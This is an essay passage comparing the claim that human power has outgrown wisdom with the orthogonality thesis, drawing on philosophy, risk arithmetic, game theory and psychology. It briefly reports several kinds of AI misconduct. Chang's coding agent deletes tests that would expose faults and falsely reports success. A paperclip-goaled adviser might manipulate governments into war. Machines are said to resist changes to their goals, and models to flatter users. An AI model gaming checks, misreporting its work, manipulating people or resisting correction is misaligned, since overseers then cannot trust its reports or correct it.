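Persson and Savulescu begin by claiming that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. Anyone with a car who lives in a crowded area could kill or injure many people today by driving into a crowd. Hardly anyone could save as many lives today single-handedly. Someone might be able to stop a terrorist's bomb, but only if a terrorist had planted one. They explain the difference by saying that a living body, or an ecosystem, works only while many of its parts work together. A murderer needs to stop only one of the vital organs that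 a doctor has to keep going.

The effects of harm also tend to last longer than those of benefits. Death is permanent, but keeping a person alive and well requires a continuing supply of food, shelter and medicine. Persson and Savulescu add that the worst pain is more intense than the greatest pleasure. Few people would accept severe torture in exchange for any amount of enjoyment afterwards.

Persson and Savulescu next claim that technology magnifies this difference. It has produced weapons that could kill billions, they write, but no device that could do a comparable amount of good. This seems too strong. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. They could reply that eradication took many thousands of people and many years, while a nuclear war could begin and end in an afternoon. That supports the claim that a few people can easily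 do great harm, but it doesn't show that technology has done more harm than good overall. So far the reverse seems true. As Ord notes, average lifespans have doubled since industrialisation, and people in the poorest countries now live longer than people in the richest countries did before it.

Third, Persson and Savulescu think that evolution has left people today still partial to themselves, to those near and dear to them, and to the near future. For most of human history, people lived in small, close-knit groups with simple tools. They could do little to affect strangers on another continent or people living a thousand years later, so natural selection did not favor caring about either. This makes it hard to act together on climate change, for instance, because many of the people it will hurt are far away or not yet born.

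Persson and Savulescu conclude from these claims that people could cause a catastrophe without wanting one. The philosopher William MacAskill had argued for optimism in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), on the grounds that people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do evil for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu accept this, but answer that most serious harm is a means to something else, a side effect or a mistake. A government that burns coal to keep its citizens warm does not want to flood a distant coast. Accidents are also more likely to do damage than good, because a complex system can go wrong in many more ways than it can go right.

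The argument explains how a few people could undo the work of many, but not how often they will. People do useful things all day and rarely drive into crowds. Large acts of destruction have also usually needed many helpers, who can refuse. Sagan recalls that Hitler's retreating troops did not carry out his orders to burn Paris and lay waste to Germany. This did not reassure Sagan much, because a confident dictatorship could keep its plans secret and tell the people involved a cover story. Amodei makes a related point about repression, which now depends on people who may refuse orders. Replacing them with machines would remove that limit.

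### Why rules arrive late

Inventions accumulate. Ord describes generations of people making small improvements and passing them on to their children, until about a hundred billion people had contributed to what humans can do today. People can use a new technique without persuading the whole world, and once it is widely known, it is very hard to take back. A law or treaty, however, needs agreement, often from people who expect to lose by it, and they have to keep obeying it year after year.

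In an essay partly reprinted by the blog Fabius Maximus in *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), von Neumann explained why banning dangerous technologies would be especially difficult. He thought useful and harmful techniques were so closely related that nobody could separate them for long, and that even military secrets lasted perhaps five years. Any country that broke a ban might gain a military advantage, so the ban would have to be worldwide. But an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if nations had already settled their main disputes. He expected people to accept such restraint only after the disasters they feared had happened, and noted that even two world wars had not disillusioned them enough.

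Safety rules have often followed disasters. The *Titanic* sank in 1912 with lifeboats for only about half the people on board, although engineers knew how to build more. Governments agreed on the first international convention on safety at sea two years later.

Competition can delay a rule even when everyone sees the danger. Amodei reports that Anthropic runs a program to detect and block answers that could help someone make biological weapons, and that it accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. A rival that dropped the same protection could charge less or keep more profit, and nothing required companies to keep it when he wrote. Each company might prefer that they all keep the protection and still be tempted to drop its own.

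The phase-out of CFCs is the best counterexample. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which led to a worldwide phase-out. In 1994 Sagan wrote that people had almost stopped making them. This case was easier than most because only a few companies made CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. Still, it shows that institutions can act before a catastrophe. Institutional knowledge also accumulates to some extent, since diplomats can copy the successful parts of one treaty into the next.

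### When many people have the means

A slow response is more dangerous when a technology spreads to many people. Amodei takes up a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wrote around 2000 that new technologies would give individuals destructive powers that only states had possessed. Amodei argues that mass killing requires both motive and ability, and that until now few people have had both. Making and releasing a deadly virus would probably take a doctorate in molecular biology, and people with the discipline to earn one usually have promising careers to lose. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to make anthrax and Ebola weapons but lacked the expertise. Amodei fears that AI could supply that expertise to anyone who wanted it.

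A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose that a tool could cause a catastrophe, and that each person with access to it has a 1 in 10 million chance of using it in any year. With N holders, the chance that at least one of them uses it is:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^N

| People with access | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
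| 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 63% |

The bottom row has many more people than the top row, but they are no worse. For a million holders to pose the same risk as a hundred, each person's yearly chance of using the tool would have to be 10,000 times lower, or 1 in 100 billion. Halving the chance would still leave a yearly risk of 4.9%.

The figure of 1 in 10 million is invented, and the calculation assumes that every holder has the same constant chance of using the tool, that holders decide independently of one another, that the police stop no one, and that every attempt succeeds.

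Changing the assumptions can greatly raise or lower the estimate. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the yearly risk from a million holders would fall to about 0.1%. But if the first hundred holders were carefully chosen scientists, people who got access later might be ten times as likely to use the tool, and a million of them would bring the yearly risk to 63%. Holders' decisions may also not be independent. Amodei notes that murderers tend to copy one another, with serial killings more common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings more common later.

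Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that few of the people who want to kill may choose a biological attack. Such an attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and might take months of patient work to prepare. He thinks this protection is too weak to rely on, because a single successful attack would be enough and some terrorists have been very patient. But the objection does suggest that a person's chance of using a tool depends on the tool, so nobody can estimate it from the number of violent people alone.

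Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* helps identify when the number of holders matters most. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an imaginary world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with simple materials such as glass, metal and a battery. In reality, a nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. But nobody knew that before physicists studied the matter, and building a weapon might have turned out to be easy.

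Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and the world cannot reliably solve its most serious global problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He does not assert that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

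The access calculation describes a threat to civilisation only if a single use of the tool is devastating, many people can get it, and defences are too weak or too slow. Cars meet only the second condition. Hundreds of millions of people have one, and some have used them to murder, but no single attack threatens civilisation. Amodei thinks defenders may be able to keep up with attackers in computer security. He is less hopeful about biology, because a disease spreads by itself, while doctors and governments have to organise testing and vaccination for huge numbers of people.

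Bostrom also describes dangers that have little to do with how many people would commit mass murder. A weapon might give a powerful state a strong reason to strike first, or millions of ordinary people might each do a little damage that adds up. The access calculation doesn't cover these dangers. Where it does apply, the average person's character hardly matters. If 999,999 of a million people with access became saints, the risk would depend on the last one. So a society could become much kinder on average and still be in greater danger.

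### The evidence that people have grown wiser

The psychologist Steven Pinker has made the best-known case that human conduct has improved a great deal. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), he reports that homicide rates in European countries fell ten- to fiftyfold from the late Middle Ages to the twentieth century. Slavery and judicial torture were once legal across much of the world, and today no state openly defends slavery. Moral concern has widened, which Ord also counts as progress, and now extends to gay people and, to some degree, animals.

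Pinker gives several reasons for the change. States took over the punishment of crimes from feuding families, and trade made other people more valuable alive than dead. Reading and travel helped people imagine the lives of strangers. He also believes that reasoning played a part, because people who get used to looking at questions impartially find it harder to explain why their own group should count for more. If he is right, the spread of knowledge that made people powerful has also made them better, and it is misleading to describe power and wisdom as being in a race.

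Even writers who believe that power has outgrown wisdom acknowledge considerable moral progress. King told his audience that Africa had only three independent nations thirty years earlier, and that thirty-five had since escaped colonial rule. The United States had passed a major civil rights law a few months before he spoke. Sagan wrote that people had often made lasting social changes that nearly everyone thought impossible. Such large changes also pose a problem for Persson and Savulescu's argument, because human genes cannot have changed much in so short a time. Whatever partiality people inherited, customs and laws have evidently extended their concern well beyond their own families.

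Nuclear weapons are a more direct test. No country has used one in war since August 1945. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but today there are nine. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. In its notes on von Neumann's essay, Fabius Maximus remarks that nuclear weapons have spread less, and caused far less international tension, than people in the 1950s expected.

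Governments have limited other weapons as well. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, bans a whole class of weapons, and by 2023 members of the later Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Public health may offer the best example of institutions working across political divisions. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and the United States both supported the campaign to eradicate smallpox, and the World Health Organization declared the disease gone in 1980.

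These successes have limits. The Soviet Union ran a large, secret biological weapons programme after signing the convention that banned it, and the convention has no inspections to catch violations. Twelve thousand warheads are still enough to cause a catastrophe. But anyone who believes that human power has outgrown human wisdom and dismisses these successes as luck should explain why so many governments gave up weapons they could have kept.

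Some of the gains would also have been impossible without the science that created the dangers. In *The perils of failing to enhance*, Fenton (2010) responds to an article in which Persson and Savulescu warned against using drugs or genetic engineering to make people more intelligent. They feared that faster scientific progress would give a morally corrupt minority new ways to do harm. Fenton replies that the same progress might make it possible to improve people morally, which is the remedy Persson and Savulescu themselves favour. Holding science back for safety could therefore prevent that remedy from being developed.

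Holding back technology would also cause deaths in more ordinary ways. In 1967 smallpox was still killing about two million people a year. At that rate, a ten-year delay in eradicating it would have meant about 20 million more deaths. Despite his worries, Sagan thought abandoning advanced technology would be a terrible mistake. If people returned to hunting and gathering, the Earth could feed only a few tens of millions of them, and they would be helpless when the next large asteroid arrived.

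This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to stop science in general. It is weaker against Sagan's advice about asteroids, which was to develop the safer technology first and wait before building the riskier one. Waiting carries a risk there too, but Sagan could compare the two dangers and argue that the danger of waiting was small.

### Can anyone measure the gap?

Pinker's figures measure how likely a person is to suffer violence, while the gap between power and wisdom mostly concerns the worst that could happen. Either could rise or fall without the other. A country might have almost no murders for fifty years and then lose most of its people in a nuclear war. Its murder rate would have accurately described daily life without indicating the risk of that war.

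Because large wars are rare, a long peace is hard to interpret. In a 2018 paper, *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that the relatively peaceful period since 1945 was not unusual for a world in which the underlying risk of war had never changed. The peace would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. The record of wars alone therefore cannot yet confirm Pinker's explanation of the peace, although Clauset's finding does not refute it.

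The same difficulty affects the record of nuclear restraint. If the chance of a nuclear attack had been 5% in every year since 1945, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would have been under 2%, so the true risk was probably lower. If it had been 1%, the chance would have been 44%, so the outcome would be unsurprising. Yet a risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century. The record is good evidence against the direst predictions of the 1950s, but it does little to show that people have the weapons under control.

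Near misses might supply more data, but both sides can cite them. Those who believe in a gap between power and wisdom can cite the submarine B-59 because its captain was ready to fire, and optimists can cite it because Arkhipov refused. Sagan's story of CFCs is similarly ambiguous, since people made a dangerous mistake and then largely corrected it. No history could count against the claim that humanity lacks wisdom if its defenders treat disasters as proof, near misses as luck, and successes as tests that were too easy.

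A disaster supports the claim that human power has outgrown human wisdom only if people had good reason to expect it and could have prevented it without unreasonable sacrifice. An asteroid that struck before anyone could have seen it coming would not count. Neither would a harmful side effect that no scientist of the time could have predicted, although Persson and Savulescu are right that such accidents become more serious as technology grows more powerful.

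Ord's estimates don't settle the matter either. The rise he describes between the last century and this one could mean that people became less wise, or only that their power grew faster than their wisdom. The estimates also rest partly on judgements about how well people will behave, so using them to prove that the gap is growing would be circular. Forecasts in this area also have a long history of being wrong. Von Neumann expected people to be intervening in the climate on a vast scale within a few decades, but Fabius Maximus observes that more than sixty years later scientists still could not predict the effects well enough to do so. Von Neumann himself warned at the end of his essay, reprinted by his old institute in *Of Historical Note*, that most first guesses about how technology will change society are wrong. He also thought that humanity seemed to have an inborn ability to come through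 such tests "after varying amounts of trouble".

The wisdom of civilisation probably can't be measured with a single score, because motives, foresight and institutions can each improve while the others get worse. Researchers could measure something narrower, such as the time between a credible warning and an effective rule, compared with the time the technology takes to spread. For CFCs, 13 years passed between the chemists' warning and the Montreal Protocol. If such delays grew longer relative to the spread of new technologies, across a list of cases chosen in advance, that would support the claim that institutions are falling behind, while shorter relative delays would weaken it.

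Synthetic DNA seems a good example of human power outgrowing human wisdom. Companies make it to order, and Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Screening orders for dangerous sequences is an obvious precaution, but no US federal law required it when he wrote in January 2026.

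## Where the two claims agree and where they part

People who accept the orthogonality thesis and people who believe in the wisdom gap both deny that growing capability brings goodness. A machine could become a far better engineer and still want only paperclips, and a country could build better weapons without getting any better at avoiding war. The psychologists Glück and Weststrate (2022) similarly write in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* that whole societies are more intelligent and better educated than ever but face an unprecedented range of problems, many of which humans have caused.

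Each claim also makes the other more worrying. If people are too careless or too divided to handle powerful technology well, they might still hope to build a superintelligence that would notice their mistakes, reject any bad goal and put things right. They could count on this if moral convergence were true, but the orthogonality thesis, if true, means they can't, and a civilisation that sets a machine's goals badly may have to live with the result. The thesis would matter much less to a civilisation wise enough to test its machines thoroughly and wait until it understood their goals.

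But the claims differ in four ways, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### Four differences

The orthogonality thesis is about agents, while the wisdom gap is about a civilisation, which has no single mind to hold a goal. Armstrong counts a society as an agent when its members act together, but much of the harm that worries Ord comes from people acting separately.

Psychologists increasingly treat wisdom as something groups can have as well as individuals, and Sternberg, Glück and Ferrari agree on this in a 2026 discussion. Ferrari gives the example of pilots and air traffic controllers, who confirm each other's instructions so that one person's lapse of attention doesn't cause a crash. Glück argues that a group can decide more wisely than its wisest member if its members know different things and try to combine what they know. A group dominated by one person can't be wiser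 than that person. Sternberg thinks wise groups are even harder to find than wise individuals, partly because groups discourage dissent and then come to believe everyone agrees. An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science raises the possibility that wisdom belongs mainly to the social setting rather than the person.

Good procedures might therefore let a civilisation of ordinary people act wisely, while a civilisation full of wise people might still fail to. The orthogonality thesis has no bearing on either case.

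The claims also differ in scope. The wisdom gap is about what humans have done, while the orthogonality thesis is about all possible minds. Bostrom describes humans as a small cluster within the space of possible minds, where even the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours because their brains are nearly identical. Intelligence and good conduct could be closely linked in humans but not in other possible minds. If people kept inventing more powerful weapons and lived in peace for the next thousand years, that would be strong evidence against the wisdom gap and almost no evidence against the orthogonality thesis.

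The thesis does not imply that the goals of real machines will be hard to predict. Bostrom suggests that if a machine's designers were competent, people could predict its goal from what the designers wanted. A machine copied from a particular person's brain might share that person's motives. The thesis would still be true even if every superintelligence people ever built turned out to be kind.

Wisdom also includes much more than good final goals. Glück lists six qualities that people need for solving difficult problems wisely:

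- a wish to explore a problem in depth
- concern for the greater good
- skill in handling emotions
- knowledge of life and people
- awareness of the limits of that knowledge
- willingness to examine oneself

Only concern for the greater good is clearly a final goal, and people who have it can lack the others. Sternberg recalls that in his late twenties he advised one of his first graduate students to take the most prestigious job offer instead of the one that fitted best. The student took it and did not fit in. Sternberg says his mistake was not realizing how much he did not know.

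The paperclip machine could have most of the other qualities without any concern for the greater good. It might study every problem deeply, understand people very well and know exactly what it didn't know. It could also show restraint, if waiting ten years would produce more paperclips. A civilisation also needs coordination, which no individual can supply.

Finally, a gap can close with time. Stanford Magazine's *Wisdom Gap* (2012) compares humanity to a 16-year-old with a new driving licence and a 500-horsepower Ferrari, who will either grow up fast or kill himself. The article suggests that growing up might start with a society recognising how much risk it was taking with nuclear weapons. That society would then naturally ask what other dangers it was neglecting, and so begin to look further ahead.

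The orthogonality thesis has no equivalent of growing up. If intelligence and goals are independent, a machine that becomes ten times more intelligent is no more likely to have a good goal than it was before. Bostrom's argument about goal preservation gives a reason to expect the machine to try to keep the goal it has. Its goal might still improve, for instance if engineers corrected it, but that improvement would not come from the machine's greater intelligence.

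### Each claim without the other

Because of these differences, each claim could be true or false regardless of whether the other is true. The table describes a possible world for each combination.

| | Power has outgrown wisdom | Wisdom has kept up with power |
|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence can go with almost any goal** | A brilliant machine with a worthless goal is possible. Nuclear-armed states have no reliable way to settle their disputes. | The same machine is possible, but people test their machines carefully and do not build it. Effective treaties follow each dangerous invention within a few years. |
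| **Intelligence brings good goals** | Intelligent individuals tend towards good goals, but nobody is becoming much more intelligent. Power builds up in tools and institutions faster than anyone becomes wiser. | People become more intelligent as their tools improve, and better people run better institutions. |

Bostrom and Ord both worry about a world in which intelligence can serve almost any goal and grows faster than moral wisdom. An optimist about institutions could accept everything Bostrom argues about possible minds and still believe that, among people, moral wisdom keeps pace. A third possibility is that intelligence itself produces moral progress, somewhat as Pinker suggests when he attributes part of the decline of violence to reasoning.

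The bottom-left world is the least obvious. Even if intelligence makes people good, a civilisation clever enough to build nuclear weapons might not be good enough to be trusted with them, because the people who use a weapon don't need the intelligence required to invent it. A physicist has to understand nuclear fission to design a bomb, but an officer can launch it by following a procedure. If studying physics had made the physicist kinder, it would have had no such effect on an officer who never studied it.

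Institutions increase power in a similar way. A ministry with 10,000 employees can organise a war that none of them could plan alone, even though none of them is unusually intelligent. As tools and organisations accumulate over the centuries, each generation can do more than the one before with roughly the same minds, so power keeps growing while any moral benefit of intelligence stays about the same.

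The bottom-left world would still be coherent even if every mind above some very high level of intelligence had to have good goals, because humans might all be far below that level. So rejecting the orthogonality thesis, even in its weakest form, doesn't show that humanity is wise enough for the power it has.

### Is wisdom a skill or a set of aims?

How much the orthogonality thesis matters to the wisdom gap depends on what wisdom is. Some philosophers consider it a skill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026), Jason Swartwood compares wise people to experts in fields such as firefighting. An experienced firefighter often sees at once what to do, but can also stop and think when a fire behaves strangely. Swartwood thinks wise people have the same kind of expertise about how to live.

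If he is right, the wisdom gap reflects uneven growth among abilities. People have become very good at physics and chemistry but have improved much less at foreseeing consequences and settling disputes. Greater intelligence could then close the gap if it improved the weaker abilities. This would be consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which is about goals and not about how abilities develop together.

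One objection is that a firefighter's goal, putting out the fire, is already settled, while a wise person has to judge which goals are worth having. Cheng-hung Tsai, who defends the skill view, accepts that experts in ordinary skills don't have to deliberate about what the skill is for. He replies that wisdom is skill in living well, and that having this skill requires knowing what well-being consists of.

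Another objection is that moral wisdom is hard to gain through practice. A firefighter can see whether the fire goes out, but someone who gives bad moral advice may never learn that it was bad. A civilisation also cannot practise avoiding extinction.

Other philosophers think that a wise person must also have good aims. In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom, or prudence, from cleverness, which can serve good or bad aims. Prudent people need cleverness, but ruthless people have it too. He held that nobody can be prudent without being good, because wickedness deceives people about what is worth aiming at. His concept of cleverness is close to Bostrom's concept of intelligence, so Aristotle could have agreed that a paperclip machine might be supremely clever and still denied that it was wise.

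Whitcomb (2011), in *Wisdom*, disagrees with Aristotle. He imagines a wise man who takes a drug for an otherwise fatal illness, and the drug makes him so depressed that he no longer values or wants a good life. People still come to him for advice, and with some prodding he gives it. Whitcomb thinks it would be unfair to say that the drug had destroyed the man's wisdom. He makes the same argument about Mephistopheles, the devil who buys Faust's soul. Mephistopheles knows which advice will ruin Faust's life, so he presumably also knows which advice would make it go well. According to legend the devil was once an angel and forgot nothing when he fell, so Whitcomb finds it implausible that he stopped being wise.

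An Aristotelian can answer that the devil stopped being wise when he began to want people's ruin. A soldier can lose courage without forgetting anything, and the same might be true of wisdom. The depressed man is a more persuasive example, but he still gives his visitors honest advice, so he may care about their lives even though he has stopped caring about his own. His case therefore does not show that wisdom can survive indifference to everyone.

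Psychologists' tests of wisdom reflect the same disagreement. In the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm, people think aloud about a difficult problem, such as what to do about a 15-year-old girl who wants to leave home immediately. Knowable Magazine reports that the researchers scored the answers from 0 to 7 on five criteria, including knowledge of human nature and the ability to tolerate uncertainty. Other tests are personality questionnaires that ask people how compassionate or open-minded they are.

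Glück and Weststrate collected findings from both kinds of test. In one study, scores on the Berlin test barely correlated with empathic concern (−0.01), which suggests that people can reason well about somebody's troubles without feeling much sympathy. For three of the questionnaires, the correlations were between 0.26 and 0.39. These figures do not settle the dispute. At least one questionnaire asks directly about compassion, so some of its correlation is built in. Berlin scores also correlated with generativity, or concern for guiding later generations (0.34), so even that test is not completely separate from people's aims.

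Many psychologists now include both skill and aims in their accounts of wisdom. Glück and Weststrate argue that wise behaviour in real life requires knowledge and reasoning, but that concern for others, openness and control of one's emotions affect how far people use them. *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom* defends a model with two parts, moral aspirations and the ability to think about a problem from several points of view. *Practical Wisdom* (2019), a chapter on what psychologists could learn from Aristotle, argues that they have largely neglected the moral part. It also argues that people with the skill but not the moral will can shape institutions that then corrupt others. If so, the bad aims of a few individuals could make a whole civilisation less wise.

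If wisdom depends partly on aims, the orthogonality thesis is directly relevant to the wisdom gap, because greater intelligence might improve everyone's foresight and planning without changing their aims. Glück suspects that the wish to work for a greater good is the hardest part of wisdom to teach adults, because people probably learn it early in life.

Designers of AI systems face the same question. In the June 2026 position paper *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang distinguishes intelligence, which is used to pursue a goal, from wisdom, which is used to judge whether anyone should pursue it. Chang gives the example of a coding agent told to clean up a software project. The agent deletes inconvenient files, along with tests that would have revealed faults in the program, and reports success. Chang therefore proposes a separate layer of software to check a system's goals before the system acts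 on them. The check would consider the period over which consequences count, whose interests count, and which losses could not be undone.

The paperclip machine shows that these questions mix skill with aims. It would plan for the distant future without help, because its goal includes making paperclips then too. It would also carefully avoid permanent damage to its factories. But it would give no weight to anyone's interests unless someone gave it a reason to, and it would not regard the death of every human as a loss. Foresight and caution are useful for almost any goal, but an agent can't tell which losses to guard against unless it cares about something in particular.

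Chang considers the objection that a truly intelligent system would ask these questions anyway, so that wisdom is just more intelligence. One of Chang's replies is that Bostrom's thesis is true and would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. This will not persuade anyone who doubts the thesis. Even if the thesis is true, it shows only that a system could be intelligent without being wise. Chang concludes that wisdom "must be installed, not deduced", which would follow only if no system ever acquired wisdom as it became more intelligent. Chang does offer some evidence, which is that faults such as flattering the user have persisted as language models have become more capable. But the paper contains no tests of the proposed layer, and Chang admits that a system trained on human deliberation may pick up patterns of reasoning that look wise.

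The proposal also depends on legitimate human authorities to set and revise the layer's rules, and Chang does not expect the layer to work out moral truth for itself. Chang grants that such authorities may be hard to identify when wrongdoers have captured an institution. A machine built this way would be only about as wise as the people who governed it. If those people lacked foresight or could not cooperate, the wisdom gap would reappear in the machine's rules.

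### An arms race between peaceful neighbours

A simple game shows how a civilisation can act unwisely even when nobody in it has a bad final goal. Two neighbouring countries, A and B, must each decide whether to build a new missile, and neither can see the other's choice. Each wants only to keep its own people safe and prosperous. The table gives each country's score for every outcome.

| | B holds off | B builds the missile |
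|---|---|---|
| **A holds off** | A: 10, B: 10 | A: −20, B: 8 |
| **A builds the missile** | A: 8, B: −20 | A: 2, B: 2 |

Both countries most prefer that neither has the missile. If only one country builds it, that country scores 8, because it has wasted the money. The other country scores −20, because its neighbour's next government might be less friendly. If both build, each scores 2, because they are fairly safe but poorer and more nervous.

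Suppose that A thinks there is a 90% chance that B will hold off. Its expected scores are:

hold off: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

build: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4

A therefore builds the missile. If B reasons the same way, it builds one too, and each country scores 2 when it could have scored 10. Holding off is the better choice only when a country is more than about 92% sure that its neighbour will hold off too.

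Even if A is certain that B wants peace, this may still happen, because A may worry that B does not trust A. The 90% is the chance that B will hold off, not that B wants peace. Neither government has miscalculated, so better arithmetic would not help.

An inspection agreement could help. If inspectors gave early warning of a missile programme, a country that had held off would have time to respond, and it might lose only 5 points instead of 20 if caught without a missile. Holding off would then score 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5, while building would still score 7.4, so both countries would hold off. Together they would act more wisely, although neither government's final goals had changed.

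Better aims could also prevent the race. Each government in the example counts only its own people. If A gave B's score the same weight as its own, holding off would be worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−12) = 16.8, and building would be worth 0.9 × (−12) + 0.1 × 4 = −10.4. A would hold off if it thought the chance of B holding off was better than one in three. The countries' goals are partial in the way that Persson and Savulescu describe, though not bad in any ordinary sense, and that partiality helps to cause the race. An impartial country would also run a greater risk of being the only one without a missile if it misjudged its neighbour.

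Game theorists call this game a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by arming, no matter what the other does. The example would become a Prisoner's Dilemma if building the missile alone scored 12 instead of 8. Each country would then prefer an advantage over its neighbour to peace between equals, and trust alone would not stop the race.

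Real arms races are more complicated. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the stag hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma are usually inadequate models of how conflict arises between states that have no authority above them. Governments usually make many decisions over several years, and they can build a few missiles and watch how a rival responds. The example shows only that two peaceful countries could end up in an arms race. To explain a particular one, historians would have to find out what each side privately wanted and feared.

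Now suppose both governments consult a superintelligent adviser whose goal is to make paperclips and which, like the machine Dung describes, answers moral questions excellently without caring about morality. It explains why they are arming, drafts the inspection agreement and correctly tells them what they owe each other. The governments had decent goals but needed a way to trust each other, which the agreement gives them. The adviser already has the knowledge and judgement they lacked, so more of either would not improve its goal.

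Whitcomb might call this adviser wise, while Aristotle would call it merely clever. Either way, the governments should ask what it gains by helping them. If a war between them would let it make more paperclips, it could use the same understanding of their fears to start one.

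## Evidence from people: does intelligence come with better conduct?

Researchers have tested whether more intelligent people treat others better. Their results bear most directly on the statistical version of the orthogonality thesis, because they show how much you can infer about a person's goals from an intelligence test score.

Doing well on one measure of goodness does not guarantee doing well on another. If a woman finds a lost wallet and works out that she ought to return it, she has reasoned well about morality, but her conduct depends on whether she returns it. And if the owner is a violent man and the wallet contains the new address of the wife who fled from him, she needs wisdom to see that the usual rule does not apply.

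### Cooperation in repeated games

Some of the best experimental evidence is about cooperation. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) reports an experiment in which students at the University of Warwick took an intelligence test. Two days later they came back to play games for money, with high scorers and low scorers in separate sessions. The researchers did not tell the students how they had been sorted. In total, 792 people took part across all versions of the experiment.

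The main game was a Prisoner's Dilemma. Players earned 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. After each round, the same two people had a 75% chance of playing another, so a match lasted four rounds on average. Against a partner who cooperates until betrayed and then always defects, steady cooperation earns an average of 4 × 48 = 192 points, while steady defection earns an average of 50 + 3 × 25 = 125.

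Both groups cooperated about equally often at first, but by the end the high scorers cooperated 80% to 90% of the time and the low scorers about 40%. The low scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points immediately but usually lost them far more later. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to follow it. When high and low scorers played in the same session, both cooperated more over time and their earnings converged, so the high scorers do not seem to have been exploiting anyone.

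This large difference in conduct probably came from the high scorers' greater skill at earning points, which both groups wanted, rather than from better motives. When the chance of another round was only 50%, cooperation stayed low in both groups, apart from one session of high scorers. In a stag hunt, where nobody gains by deserting a partner who cooperates, the two groups did equally well. The researchers also asked students whether they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, and the groups' answers did not differ significantly. Companies that secretly agree to keep their prices high also cooperate for their own gain, at their customers' expense.

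The experiment is more encouraging about the wisdom gap. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism, raised cooperation only temporarily, while the effect of intelligence lasted. If decent people often give up long-term gains for short-term ones, better planning could help them a lot.

But intelligence can also hinder cooperation. For a follow-up experiment in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about one another's intelligence. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell because more intelligent players put less trust in less intelligent partners. In another game, where two players had to coordinate but preferred slightly different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome.

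### Psychopathy

Games for small prizes reveal little about whether someone cares about other people. Studies of psychopathy address that question more directly. Psychopathy is a cluster of personality traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse, impulsiveness and a tendency to manipulate people. Films often portray psychopaths as brilliant, like Hannibal Lecter in *The Silence of the Lambs*, and one of the earliest clinical descriptions, from 1941, listed "good intelligence" among their characteristics.

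Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, combined 94 studies with a total of 46,784 participants. These are some of the correlations they found between intelligence and antisocial traits:

| Trait | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|
| Psychopathy overall | −0.07 |
| Emotional side, such as lack of empathy and remorse | −0.16 |
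| Interpersonal side, such as charm and manipulation | 0.14 |
| Boldness | 0.15 |
| Antisocial personality disorder | −0.13 |

A correlation of −0.07 is tiny. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 48% of people with above-average intelligence would be above average in psychopathy, compared with 52% of people with below-average intelligence. For lack of empathy and remorse, the figures would be about 45% and 55%.

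That second result is the most relevant to the orthogonality thesis, because people without empathy or remorse do not seem to care about others for their own sake. More intelligent people were slightly less like this, as believers in moral convergence would expect. But they also scored slightly higher for charm and manipulation, which are useful whatever a person wants. The manipulation finding is shaky, because it barely reached statistical significance and disappeared when the researchers looked at verbal and non-verbal intelligence separately.

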